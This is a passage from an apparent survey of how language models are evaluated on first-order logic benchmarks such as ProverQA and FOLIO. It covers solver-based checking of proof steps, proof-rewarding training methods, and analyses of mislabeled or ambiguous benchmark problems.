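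In QMFOL, a depth of 20 means a chain of 20 rules, whereas in the Prolog problems, depth is the length of the longest branch in a tree of rules, and the solver has to check the other branches too. At depth 20, the typical Prolog program has about 1,800 rules and 4,900 facts, and a proof needs all of them.

Depth and text length are also almost inseparable there, with a correlation of 0.97. To separate them, the researchers created programs of constant length and asked questions at different depths about each one. They tested four open-weight models and averaged their accuracy:

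| Depth | Accuracy when programs grow with depth | Accuracy with program length fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

A question at depth 0 only requires finding a fact in the program. The models did this almost perfectly in a program of about 130 tokens, but scored 13.6 points lower in one of about 2,600. With the length fixed, increasing the depth from 0 to 10 lowered scores by another 17.2 points. For a shallow question, most of the longer program is irrelevant but resembles the relevant part, which may explain why the added length did more harm here than the filler did in QMFOL.

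ProverQA's proofs are much shorter, with at most nine steps. A Prolog problem of depth 4 has about nine rules, and the four open-weight models averaged 97.8% at that depth when the program contained nothing else. This result and the stable scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on chains of 20 rules suggest that the number of steps in a ProverQA problem is no longer a serious obstacle for strong models with built-in reasoning.

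Problems of this size can still be hard for other reasons. On JustLogic, GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% overall and 84% on proofs that use six or seven argument forms, even though it handled much larger proofs in Prolog. JustLogic's problems use a wider range of inferences and deliberately odd premises, such as "If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus". So if a strong model fails a hard ProverQA problem, the length of the proof is a less likely cause than a backward inference, an exclusive or, a misleading distractor or a fault in the problem's text.

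## Checking the model's proof instead of its answer

An accuracy score counts a problem as solved whenever the model picks the right label, even if the model guessed, made two mistakes that cancelled out, or wrote steps that do not support its answer.

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a ProofWriter problem on which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both reached the right conclusion, but only GPT-4o's reasoning was valid. Two of GPT-3.5 Turbo's steps added information not in the premises, another contradicted the premises, and together the steps did not lead to the conclusion. The researchers used their own checking system, MATP, on 10,830 responses from ten models. Models with built-in reasoning, especially DeepSeek-R1, wrote more coherent proofs than general models with similar accuracy.

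### How a solver checks one step

ProverQA stores a formula for every premise, so a checker does not have to translate the problem. The model only has to write its own steps as formulas and list the premises or earlier conclusions each step relies on. The solver then checks each step separately using proof by refutation. A step is valid if the cited formulas and the negation of its conclusion cannot all be true.

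Zhang and colleagues print a ProverQA problem stating that a man named Jayceon does not have raw talent, and that he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. Before training on ProverQA, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly concluded from these premises that Jayceon is not dedicated. After training, it correctly concluded that he is.

| | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Cited premises | ¬talent, talent ⊕ dedicated | ¬talent, talent ⊕ dedicated |
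| Conclusion | dedicated | ¬dedicated |
| Formula the solver adds | ¬dedicated | dedicated |
| Situation in which all three hold | none | no talent, but dedicated |
| Verdict | valid | invalid |

If Jayceon had neither talent nor dedication, the exclusive or would be false, so the three formulas for the valid step contradict each other. For the invalid step, the solver finds a case where both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

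The same test exposes the fallacy of denying the antecedent. From "If Alex is a manager, Alex has access" and "Alex is not a manager", a model may conclude that Alex has no access. The solver adds "Alex has access" to the premises and finds no contradiction, because Alex could have access for another reason. In Zhang and colleagues' example, Alex has access as an engineer.

The result also depends on which formulas the solver may use. MATP tests each statement against all the problem's premises. This finds unsupported statements, but a single step that jumped straight to the right answer would pass. A checker that uses only the cited premises can also catch a step that cites the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues limit each step to four sources and one inference rule, so the model has to write out its intermediate conclusions.

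No list of valid steps can show that a goal is Uncertain, so checking steps is most useful for problems labeled True or False.

### Training a model on verified steps

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced PROOF-R1, the training method that brought Qwen3-8B to 92.6% on ProverQA's hard problems when the model also received the formulas. During training, the model writes eight responses to each problem. A response contains free reasoning followed by a list of steps. Every step includes its sources, its conclusion as a formula, and one of eight inference rules, such as modus ponens. A final entry matches the last conclusion to one of the answer options.

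A program goes through the steps in order and checks four things:

1. The step has the required format.
2. The conclusion follows from the cited formulas, according to Z3.
3. The step correctly applies the rule it names.
4. The conclusion adds something. It may not repeat an earlier statement or be true in every situation, as "Jayceon is humble or he is not" would be.

A step earns 0 points if its format is wrong, 0.1 if only the format is right, 0.3 if the conclusion also follows, and 1 if it passes all four checks.

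If a conclusion follows from its sources, the program adds it to a list of verified conclusions. Later steps may cite only the premises and the conclusions on this list. In Jayceon's problem, the untrained model used "Jayceon is not dedicated" to conclude that he stays humble, which is the wrong answer. The program rejected this step too, because the conclusion it cited was not on the list.

The trained model continued from "Jayceon is dedicated". One premise is that if he is dedicated, he either achieves success or stays humble, but not both. Another is that he achieves success. So he does not stay humble, and the goal is False.

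Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a whole response when its answer is right, including any invalid or irrelevant steps. PROOF-R1 also changes this part of training. The program traces the citations from the final conclusion back to the premises, and only the steps it reaches share the reward for a right answer or the penalty for a wrong one. This encourages the model to connect its steps to the goal. In another printed problem, the untrained model derived a valid fact that would have helped it, but answered Uncertain without using it.

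If every step that the answer depends on passes the solver's check, the premises entail the answer. Zhang and colleagues prove this by working through the steps in order. The first step follows from premises alone, and each later step follows from premises and conclusions already shown to follow from them. Their proof assumes that the formulas match the English and that the premises are consistent, since contradictory premises would let vacuous steps pass.

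### Correct answers and verified steps

Zhang and colleagues measure proof quality with two rates, both calculated over individual steps rather than whole proofs. The formal verification rate is the percentage of steps whose conclusion follows from sources that are premises or verified conclusions. The rule verification rate is stricter and also requires the step, and any earlier step it cites, to apply its named rule correctly.

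The table compares these rates with the percentage of correct answers before and after training with PROOF-R1:

| Model | Level | Correct answers | Formal verification rate | Rule verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | all | 46.3 | 50.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | hard | 35.9 | 42.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | all | 54.0 | 54.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | hard | 38.8 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
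| GLM-Z1-9B, before | all | 71.8 | 82.6 | 52.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, before | hard | 62.3 | 76.0 | 41.9 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, after | all | 89.3 | 95.0 | 87.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, after | hard | 80.2 | 90.8 | 83.2 |

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46.3% of the problems correctly, but only 9.2% of its steps passed the stricter check. Part of this gap comes from wrong rule names, which do not make a conclusion false. In Jayceon's problem, for example, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B named the rule for proving an exclusive or in a step that drew a conclusion from one. But about half of Llama's steps also failed the looser check, which ignores rule names.

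The stricter rate falls as the problems get harder. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 68.7% on easy problems, 34.1% on medium ones and 19.4% on hard ones. Qwen3-8B, which has built-in reasoning, reached 97.5%, 96.6% and 90.2%.

Even with 90.2% of steps passing, many proofs can still be flawed. If failures were spread evenly over all steps, only about 54% of six-step proofs would have none. The real share is probably higher, because a rejected step also causes the steps that cite it to fail, which concentrates failures in fewer proofs.

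A model's answers can reveal little about its proofs. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B with the full method and another without the rewards for verified steps. On hard problems, the version without these rewards answered 90.3% correctly, compared with 92.6% for the full method, but its rule verification rate was 57.7%, compared with 90.2%.

Training on ProverQA also improved Qwen3-8B's proofs on FOLIO, but they remained much weaker than its proofs on ProverQA. Its rule verification rate on FOLIO rose from 38.9% to 59.7%, although Zhang and colleagues had added seven kinds of quantifier rule to the list so that FOLIO's proofs could pass. The test covered only 51 problems, with three responses to each.

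A fault in Z3 is unlikely to explain these results. Zhang and colleagues had three other programs recheck 6,129 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and two trained versions of it. None of the programs contradicted Z3 on any step that both could decide. About 39% of the steps that Z3 could decide were invalid.

### Rewarding only complete proofs

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (March 2026) presents PRoSFI, a simpler training method that gives one reward to the whole response. A correct answer earns 1 point if every step passes the solver's check and 0.3 if any step fails. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

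The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 769 ProverQA problems, once with PRoSFI and once with a reward for the answer alone. They also tested both versions on their 128 extra-hard ProverGen problems, for which Qwen2.5-32B wrote the background stories. They call a response sound if its answer is correct and its reasoning is valid.

| Reward | Hard, correct | Hard, sound | Extra, correct | Extra, sound |
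|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Answer and steps (PRoSFI) | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly, and 9.0% of its responses were sound. Rewarding only the answer roughly doubled its accuracy, but about three quarters of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning. PRoSFI raised accuracy slightly further and made most of the proofs sound.

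The researchers used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge soundness, so the exact percentages depend on its reliability. They also left out all problems labeled Uncertain, which makes it easier to guess the right label without a proof.

The accuracy scores depend heavily on the set-up. Because PRoSFI's code was not public, Zhang and colleagues built their own version and applied it to the same base model. The resulting model answered at most 40.0% of the hard problems correctly. Their test included Uncertain problems, which may account for part of the difference.

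PRoSFI first had the model write complete proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Few of these proofs ran without errors, and those that did relied mostly on general-purpose commands that had little to do with the model's own reasoning. The model was able to write one formula per step, which left the solver to find a detailed proof of each step.

### Valid steps that stop too early

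The opposite problem also occurs, in which a model writes valid steps but never reaches the answer. Canoğlu and Qara found this in November 2026 with a pipeline that uses a prover to check a model's proof and then tries to finish it. The models receive only the English text, and the pipeline has three stages:

1. The model describes what would prove the goal and what would prove its negation. It then lists its derivations, each with its sources, and chooses a label.
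2. For each derivation, a language model translates the sources and the conclusion into formulas, and Prover9 tests whether the conclusion follows.
3. If the model answered Uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the goal, then its negation, from the original premises and the derivations that passed. If it finds a proof, the pipeline changes the label.

One of the ProverQA problems concerns a snake called Forest, and its goal is that Forest can survive in harsh environments. GPT-5 Nano correctly worked out that Forest is either carnivorous or venomous but not both, and then that Forest is carnivorous. It stopped there and answered Uncertain, explaining that the premises did not show that Forest was adaptable. Four more steps would have completed the proof:

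1. A carnivorous Forest is either stealthy or camouflaged, but not both.
2. Forest is not camouflaged, so he is stealthy.
3. Any snake that is stealthy or agile is adaptable, so Forest is adaptable.
4. If Forest is adaptable, he can survive in harsh environments.

On ProverQA, about 95% of the models' derivations passed the check, yet the models answered Uncertain on 47.4% of the problems labeled True or False. The unfinished proofs behind these Uncertain answers averaged 4.9 derivations, compared with 8.7 in successful proofs. Every derivation was valid in 71% of the unfinished proofs and in 75% of the proofs behind correct True or False answers. The share of valid steps is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will finish a proof, so a checker also has to test whether the steps reach the goal.

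Repair by the prover helped all five models on the 210 hard ProverQA problems:

| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 65.7 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.6 | 76.2 |
| Average | 65.0 | 78.8 |

The models that had given up most often gained the most. Average scores ranged from 52.9 to 74.3% before repair, and afterwards all five models were within five points of one another.

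Among the True and False problems that the models had called Uncertain, repair found the right label for 48.2% and a wrong one for 8.7%, mostly because the translated formulas contradicted each other. It left the other 43.1% as Uncertain, including the problem about Forest. A likely reason is that the rule about adaptability in GPT-5 Nano's translation of the whole problem applies to "any snake", but the translation has no premise that Forest is a snake. A reader can tell this from the text, but the prover needs it as a premise.

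Most of the improvement came from the prover's own search. When Canoğlu and Qara gave it only the original premises, average accuracy still reached 77.0%. Adding the models' validated derivations raised this to 78.8%. Adding all derivations, including those that had failed the check, gave 77.0% again, so the derivations helped only after the prover had filtered them.

The pipeline never changes an answer of True or False. Canoğlu and Qara tested whether it should, using 2,500 such answers from four benchmarks. The prover would have overturned only 13 of them, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one in seven cases and correcting a mistake in three.

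The pipeline's check of each step is also more lenient than PROOF-R1's, because a derivation can pass even if one of its sources has failed. On ProverQA, 4.7% of the accepted derivations had a failed source. Such a derivation is valid given its sources, but it may rest on a false statement.

### Proofs in a small formal language

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's 2026 benchmark suite, ProofGrid, needs no translation from English because its problems are written as abstract logical formulas and equations. Most of its 15 tasks use NDL, a small language for natural deduction proofs, which build a conclusion step by step from basic inference rules. The instructions for NDL fit into a short prompt. In some tasks the model writes a proof, and in others it checks one, restores hidden parts or fills gaps.

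The ProofGrid checker overlooks minor slips, such as those in notation, that would make a strict checker reject a good proof. It reports the first real error in the reasoning. This lets researchers judge a model's plan for a proof separately from its skill in writing the proof down. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the best models often had a good strategy even when they made mistakes in carrying it out.

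The evaluation covered 24 models released since late 2024. On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. The same three models scored within four points of one another on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems with short final answers. On a task from another part of the suite, o3 wrote correct proofs for 22% of the problems and o4-mini for 6%. Frontier models did well on several of the basic tasks, but no model could solve the hardest ones.

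Because the tasks are related, Arkoudas and Batzoglou could also compare a model's proofs with its separate judgments about whether one statement follows from others. Models often used an invalid inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when given it on its own. Even the best models were inconsistent in this way. To measure this, they introduced an Epistemic Stability Index, which compares the inferences in a model's proofs with its verdicts on those inferences elsewhere.

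An invalid step in a proof is weak evidence that a model does not understand the rule involved, because the model may recognize the mistake when it checks that step alone. A model might therefore find some of its own errors by reviewing its steps one at a time, although it would still miss any that it misjudges in isolation.

### Sound steps that a checker rejects

A checker can also reject steps that a careful reader would accept. Canoğlu and Qara recorded how often their pipeline rejected each kind of step on FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA combined:

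| Kind of step | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| Joining two statements with "and" | 1.9 |
| Modus ponens | 2.8 |
| Ruling out one side of an "or" | 4.0 |
| Applying a universal rule to an individual | 11.5 |
| Several inferences compressed into one | 21.5 |
| Restating a claim in other words | 28.7 |

The prover can easily handle several inferences at once, but the model's list of sources is often incomplete. In 25.5% of the rejected compressed steps, the model's explanation included a premise or earlier conclusion that was missing from its list, compared with 4.2% of the accepted ones. The reasoning may be sound, but the prover doesn't receive everything the step depends on.

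Other steps rely on knowledge missing from the premises. In one FOLIO problem, a model applied rules about restaurants to Subway without a premise that Subway is a restaurant. In another, a model concluded that Beijing is not in southern China because it is in northern China. Most readers would accept both steps, but the prover was right to reject them under formal entailment. The percentages in the table therefore do not directly measure the prover's mistakes.

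Some rejected steps were not proper conclusions. For example, one model listed "No information about whether the lion likes the dog is present" as a derivation, but this is a comment on the premises and has no natural translation into first-order logic.

Rejections were most common on FOLIO, at 15.0% of derivations, compared with 5.0% on ProofWriter and 4.7% on ProverQA. FOLIO's premises use the most natural language, so models are more likely to draw on everyday knowledge or have trouble translating them.

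In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in mathematics. In October 2026 they released a set of proofs for training models to check mathematical reasoning. A language model writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean, and Lean checks the formal version. Every step before the first one that fails counts as correct, and the rest count as incorrect. A small mistake in the Lean code can therefore cause a sound English step, and every step after it, to be marked wrong.

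To see how often this happened, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of proofs without seeing their labels. It disagreed with the label on only one of the 52 proofs labeled correct. Of the 47 labeled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20. By Claude's judgment, almost all the proofs that passed in this sample were sound, but so were many of those that failed.

A second review looked at the kind of error behind each failure. When the formal code caused the failure, such as a rewriting command used in the wrong direction, the judge considered 77 to 93% of the rejected steps sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed all proofs whose first failure was of this kind, 35.8% of the incorrect proofs. The filter probably missed some false rejections, because the judge still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound in each of the two largest remaining groups.

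False rejections appear to be much rarer when a model writes its steps directly as formulas, as in PROOF-R1. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge 2,000 steps without showing it the verdicts of the solver, Z3. Z3 had found 772 invalid. GPT-5.5 agreed on 767, called two valid and was unsure about three. It judged only whether each formula followed from its sources, so the test could not detect a formula that failed to express the original model's English reasoning.

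## Errors found by inspecting problems and proofs

Qi and colleagues read 60 randomly chosen ProverQA problems, 20 from each level, to look for faults that the automatic checks had missed. They found no translation errors or indirect contradictions, and concluded that the likelihood of errors is below 2%.

### What no errors in 60 problems can show

The sample is too small for that conclusion. If a share p of all problems is faulty, the chance that 60 random problems are all sound is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is still about 30% when p is 2%.

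The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Problems read, all sound | Upper bound on the error rate | Faulty problems this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20, from one level | 13.9% | about 70 of 500 |
| 60, from all levels | 4.9% | about 73 of 1,500 |
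| 149, from all levels | 2.0% | about 30 of 1,500 |

Qi and colleagues would have needed 149 error-free problems to support their figure at this level of confidence. Their 20 problems at the hard level are consistent with an error rate of almost 14% for that level, where translation errors are more likely to matter because the proofs are long.

The bound also assumes that the readers noticed every fault, which is difficult in long problems, such as a hard one with 35 premises that Canoğlu and Qara discuss. Qi and colleagues do not say how many people read the sample or whether they compared each sentence with its formula.

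They also treat their fine-tuning results as a check on quality, because training on generated problems improved a model's scores on other datasets. The improvement suggests that most of the problems are usable, but training can help even when some examples are wrong, so the result does not show whether the error rate is 1% or 5%.

### Buster, "but not necessarily both"

The problem about the dog Buster, which Qi and colleagues print as their example of the hard level, contains a fault of the kind they were looking for. Three of its eight premises use "or", each with a different ending:

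| Wording | Meaning as written | Meaning in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| responds to calls or follows routines "(but not both)" | exclusive | exclusive |
| playful or loving "(or both)" | inclusive | inclusive |
| obedient or playful, "but not necessarily both" | inclusive | exclusive |

The first three steps of the proof establish that Buster is obedient. The fourth concludes that he is therefore not playful, and the fifth that he must be loving, since he is playful or loving. The fourth step is valid only if Buster cannot be both obedient and playful, but "not necessarily both" means that he may be both.

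If we take the sentence as written, two situations are possible:

| | Obedient | Playful | Loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | True | False | True |
| Second situation | True | True | False |

In both situations, Buster ignores calls, follows routines, listens to commands, behaves properly, is well-trained and has good manners, so all the other premises hold too. The goal, that Buster is loving, is true in the first and false in the second. The right answer is therefore Uncertain, but the benchmark's label is True. This scoring favors models that overlook the word "necessarily" over models that read the sentence carefully.

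Deleting that one word would repair the problem. ProverGen's automatic word comparison misses errors of this kind. Prover9 presumably received an exclusive or, since the stored proof depends on one, and the label True is correct given that formula.

### Paola, who is "actually both"

In the worked example about Paola, which Qi and colleagues placed in their test prompts, the goal is that she is artistically inclined. The intended proof has five steps:

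1. Paola appreciates beauty, so she enjoys manual work.
2. She also values attention to detail, so she can craft with her hands.
3. Anyone who crafts with their hands has practical skills, so Paola has them.
4. She is either skilled in mathematics or has practical skills, but not both, so she is not skilled in mathematics.
5. She is either skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, so she is artistically inclined.

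The premise used in step 5 adds that she is "actually both". This contradicts step 4 and states the goal, so a solver can copy the answer from one sentence and skip the first four steps.

The label is still True because the intended premises and the literal sentence both support it. Comparing answers would therefore not reveal the error, even though the reasoning depth has fallen from five steps to one. A different goal, "Paola is skilled in mathematics", would have revealed it, because that statement is False according to the intended proof but true according to the text.

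Two faulty examples cannot give an error rate for the benchmark, because Qi and colleagues chose which problems to print and do not state whether Paola's is one of the 1,500. But the examples cast doubt on the check of 60 problems. If the researchers overlooked these wordings in examples they selected for publication, they may have overlooked similar ones in the sample.

### Contradictions that appear in translation

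Canoğlu and Qara found many more cases in which ProverQA's text did not match a set of formulas. In their pipeline, a language model translates the English of problems it has left Uncertain into formulas, which are then given to Prover9 to try to settle the answer. Prover9's results changed 378 answers across all four benchmarks, 52 of them to a wrong label. Canoğlu and Qara then used Z3 to test whether the formulas behind each change could all be true together.

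In 41 of the 52 wrong changes, the formulas for the premises contradicted each other, and 39 of these 41 were on ProverQA. Contradictory premises entail every statement, and the pipeline tries to prove the goal before its negation, so all 41 answers became True. The correct label was False in 28 cases and Uncertain in 13. Another 28 changes also relied on contradictory formulas but gave the right answer because the correct label happened to be True.

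That makes 69 vacuous changes in total. They have several sources:

| Source of the contradiction | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| The original premises, with an "either ... or" translated as inclusive | 17 |
| The original premises, for other reasons | 39 |
| A conclusion that the model had added | 13 |

All 56 cases in the first two rows come from ProverQA. The added conclusions include "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice", which is a statement about the premises rather than about Charlie. The model translated it as the negation of a formula that is always true, so the translation is always false.

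The vacuous proofs made the pipeline's True answers less reliable. On ProverQA, the share of True answers that were correct fell from 88.9% before the repairs to 81.4% afterwards, while the share for False answers rose from 93.2% to 94.0%. If the pipeline had rejected every change that rested on a contradiction, 133 of the 138 remaining changes on ProverQA would have been correct, but accuracy would have fallen by 1.5 points because 27 of the vacuous proofs had reached the right label by luck.

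One of the printed cases shows how an "either ... or" can produce a contradiction. The goal is that a woman named Michelle is creative, and the label is False. The relevant part of the reasoning is:

1. Michelle is open-minded, because she pursues her passions.
2. She is curious or explores new ideas, and she does not explore new ideas, so she is curious.
3. If she is open-minded, she is either curious or able to find unique solutions, but not both. So she cannot find unique solutions.
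4. She could find them if she either embraced uncertainty or thought outside the box, but not both. She does embrace uncertainty, so she must also think outside the box.

The next rule covers everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults". Such people can express themselves, and another premise states that Michelle cannot. The two readings of "or" now lead to different results:

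| Reading of the rule | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Michelle thinks outside the box, so she can express herself. | The premises contradict each other. |
| Exclusive | The rule must not apply to her, so she also brings joy to adults. | The premises are consistent. |

The proof can continue if the "or" is read as exclusive. Other premises establish that Michelle inspires children. If she were creative, she would either inspire children or bring joy to adults, but not both. She does both, so she is not creative. GPT-5 Nano translated the rule with an inclusive "or", and the pipeline changed its answer from Uncertain to True.

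GPT-5 Nano's formula differs from what the generator intended, but it is a fair reading of the English. The rule does not say "but not both", although three of the other printed premises do. An "either...or" condition like this one usually includes people who meet both parts. For example, a museum that admits anyone who either has a ticket or is a member will not turn away a member who has a ticket.

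These results concern the formulas the tested models wrote, so they do not show that ProverQA's stored formulas contradict each other. Michelle's premises are consistent when read as the generator intended. An Uncertain label is also evidence that the stored formulas are consistent, since Prover9's final check would normally have exposed a contradiction.

The count of 56 cases combines five models and can include the same ambiguous sentence up to five times, so it is not the number of faulty problems. The pipeline also changed answers only when a model had first answered Uncertain. Canoğlu and Qara do not report a cause for 39 of the 56 cases. Some could be mistranslations by the models, and others could come from text that contradicts itself, as Paola's does.

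### What the text leaves out

Some generated problems, such as the one about Forest the snake, also omit what kind of creature they are about. Canoğlu and Qara found that GPT-5 Nano's translation of that problem needed two extra formulas before a prover could reach the goal, and that neither was enough alone. One states that Forest is a snake. The other was needed because the model had made "carnivorous snake" a separate predicate, and it states that if Forest is carnivorous, he is a carnivorous snake.

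Buster's problem has the same gap. Two of its rules apply to dogs, but no premise states that Buster is a dog. This is probably because the generator's formulas have no predicate for the animal's category, as in the rule about playful cats. The easy example doesn't have this problem because its text calls Anakin "a domesticated elephant".

Most readers will assume that Buster is a dog, since a problem about dogs would otherwise make little sense. Under a strict reading, the lack of a premise saying so would be enough to make the goal Uncertain, even with "necessarily" removed. The number of errors in ProverQA therefore depends partly on which unstated premises a reader may assume, and anyone reporting an error rate would first have to state what is allowed.

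### Errors in hand-written problems

Human experts also make mistakes when they write logical problems, and researchers have inspected their work more thoroughly. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked FOLIO's validation data, which contains 73 sets of premises and 202 conclusions. Two reviewers with training in logic each examined half of the entries, then cross-checked the other half. They corrected 17 labels, about 8.4% of the conclusions.

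Errors in the formulas were more common. The reviewers found them in 117 of the 275 entries (42.5%). Of these, 29 had syntax errors, such as a missing bracket or a misspelled predicate, and the other 88 had well-formed formulas that misrepresented the English. An entry counts as wrong if any of its sentences has a wrong formula, and a set of premises has about six sentences on average. From this, Brunello and colleagues estimate that about 18% of individual sentences have a wrong formula.

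The two reviewers also marked 49 entries as ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula was defensible. One recurring cause was "either ... or". For example, the "or" in "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" can be inclusive or exclusive, and the reviewers chose the exclusive reading by convention. Although both reviewers were trained, they initially disagreed in 10.2% of cases about whether an entry was ambiguous.

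FOLIO test-takers usually see only the English, so a wrong formula does no harm unless the label depends on it. In ProverQA, the label comes from the formula, and a translation error appears in the English that the test-taker reads.

Labels can still be wrong after known errors have been removed. Canoğlu and Qara used the 182 FOLIO problems left after Olausson and colleagues excluded 22 as faulty. One problem that they drew at random for a case study has a doubtful label. Its premises imply that Subway does not receive many negative reviews, and one premise is that some restaurants without take-out service receive many. The goal, that Subway does not provide take-out service, is labeled False. That label would be right if all restaurants without take-out received many negative reviews, but the premise covers only some of them. Canoğlu and Qara believe the right label is Uncertain, and Z3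 confirmed that neither the goal nor its negation follows.

### Errors in human-written proofs

Human-written proofs contain further kinds of error. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, examined P-FOLIO, which adds step-by-step proofs by human annotators to FOLIO. They used 386 proofs for problems labeled True or False, and only where the published formulas supported the label without repair. The language model o3-mini translated each step into a formula, and Z3 tested whether the step followed from the premises or earlier steps that the annotator had cited:

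| Result | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited sources | 1,075 |
| Follows from the complete premises, but not from the cited sources | 191 |
| Does not follow even from the complete premises | 39 |
| Total checked | 1,305 |

Most of the 230 failures were therefore citation errors. In one proof, the annotator concludes that some German politician belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. For this step, the annotator cites the premise that Heinrich Schmidt belonged to both bodies but omits the premise that he was a German politician.

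Ansari and Liza read the other 39 steps by hand. They attribute 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to o3-mini's translations and 7 to FOLIO's published formulas. One example of each shows the difference:

- **Reasoning:** A premise denies that the song "As It Was" is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that neither part is true, but a denial of the whole requires only one part to be false.
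- **Translation:** The annotator correctly wrote that Wildfeed is a program. The published formulas treat "Wildfeed" as a property, while o3-mini treated it as the name of an individual, so the step no longer matched its premise.
- **Published formula:** The English premise calls Bob a businessman, but its formula records only that he is a "business person". The annotator's step was sound, but Z3 could not derive it.

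The 21 reasoning errors are 1.6% of the checked steps. The rate in P-FOLIO as a whole could be higher, because Ansari and Liza had already excluded 354 problems whose formulas the solver could read but whose labels those formulas did not support. Passing results were not always reliable. The researchers inspected 50 steps that had passed and judged o3-mini's translation faithful in 46.

ProverGen should avoid most citation and reasoning errors because its program records which facts and rule support each step as it builds the tree. Its English proofs can still fail. The fourth step in the Buster example cites the right premise, but the English sentence for that premise does not support the conclusion.

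It is unclear whether ProverQA has fewer wrong labels than FOLIO. The 4.9% upper bound for the whole benchmark is lower than FOLIO's 8.4%, but the bound for the hard level is 13.9%. FOLIO was also inspected more thoroughly. Reviewers examined every entry, corrected the formulas and had a solver recheck the labels.

### Label errors near the top of the scale

Label errors matter more as models' scores rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.4% on the hard level, getting 218 of 500 problems wrong, and label errors could explain only a minority of those. Qwen3.5 27B later scored 98.0% on easy problems, which would leave ten wrong in a set of 500. A label error rate of 2%, the limit that Qi and colleagues propose, could account for all ten.

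The effect on comparisons depends on whether the wrong labels are random. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong at random, and that a model's mistake on one of these problems matches the wrong label half the time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| Measured accuracy | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| Real error rate | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Measured error rate | 5.9 | 8.7 |

The gap between the models shrinks only slightly, from 3.0 to 2.8 points. But model B actually makes four times as many mistakes as model A, while its measured error rate is only about one and a half times as high.

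Errors like the one in Buster's problem are not random, because they penalize one particular way of reading. Suppose that 25 of 500 problems have such a sentence, so that the right answer is Uncertain but the label is True. Model C reads these sentences literally, while model D usually assumes that "or" is exclusive:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 475 sound problems | 466 | 451 |
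| Matches the wrong label on the other 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Measured accuracy | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Accuracy after correcting the labels, if model D answered Uncertain on the other five | 98.2 | 91.2 |

Model D appears slightly better, but model C is seven points better. These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how often such sentences occur in ProverQA.

FOLIO provides a real example of errors that hide a difference between models. Brunello and colleagues asked three models to translate FOLIO's English into logic and compared the results with the original formulas, then repeated the test with the corrected ones. The table gives the percentage of translations that were equivalent to the reference formula:

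| Model | Original formulas | Corrected formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 |

Gemma's lead over the next model grew from 2.5 to 12.7 points. The models also received a corrected list of predicates in the second test, which may account for some of the improvement. The test measured translation rather than the choice of a label, but in both kinds of test, wrong references would lower the most accurate model's score the most.

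Small score differences on FOLIO's labels are similarly unreliable. After Canoğlu and Qara's repairs, their five models scored between 87.4% and 89.0%. On 182 problems, the best and worst models differ by only three answers, so a few more labels like Subway's could change the ranking.

If 5% of ProverQA's labels contradicted the English text, a model that reasoned correctly from that text alone could not score above 95%. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the formulas as well, and a model that follows the formulas can give the expected answer even when the English is wrong. A model that receives only the English could score above 95% if it had learned to give the generator's answer where the text supports a different one, for instance by training on thousands of ProverGen problems.

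## Methods for testing whether the text matches the logic

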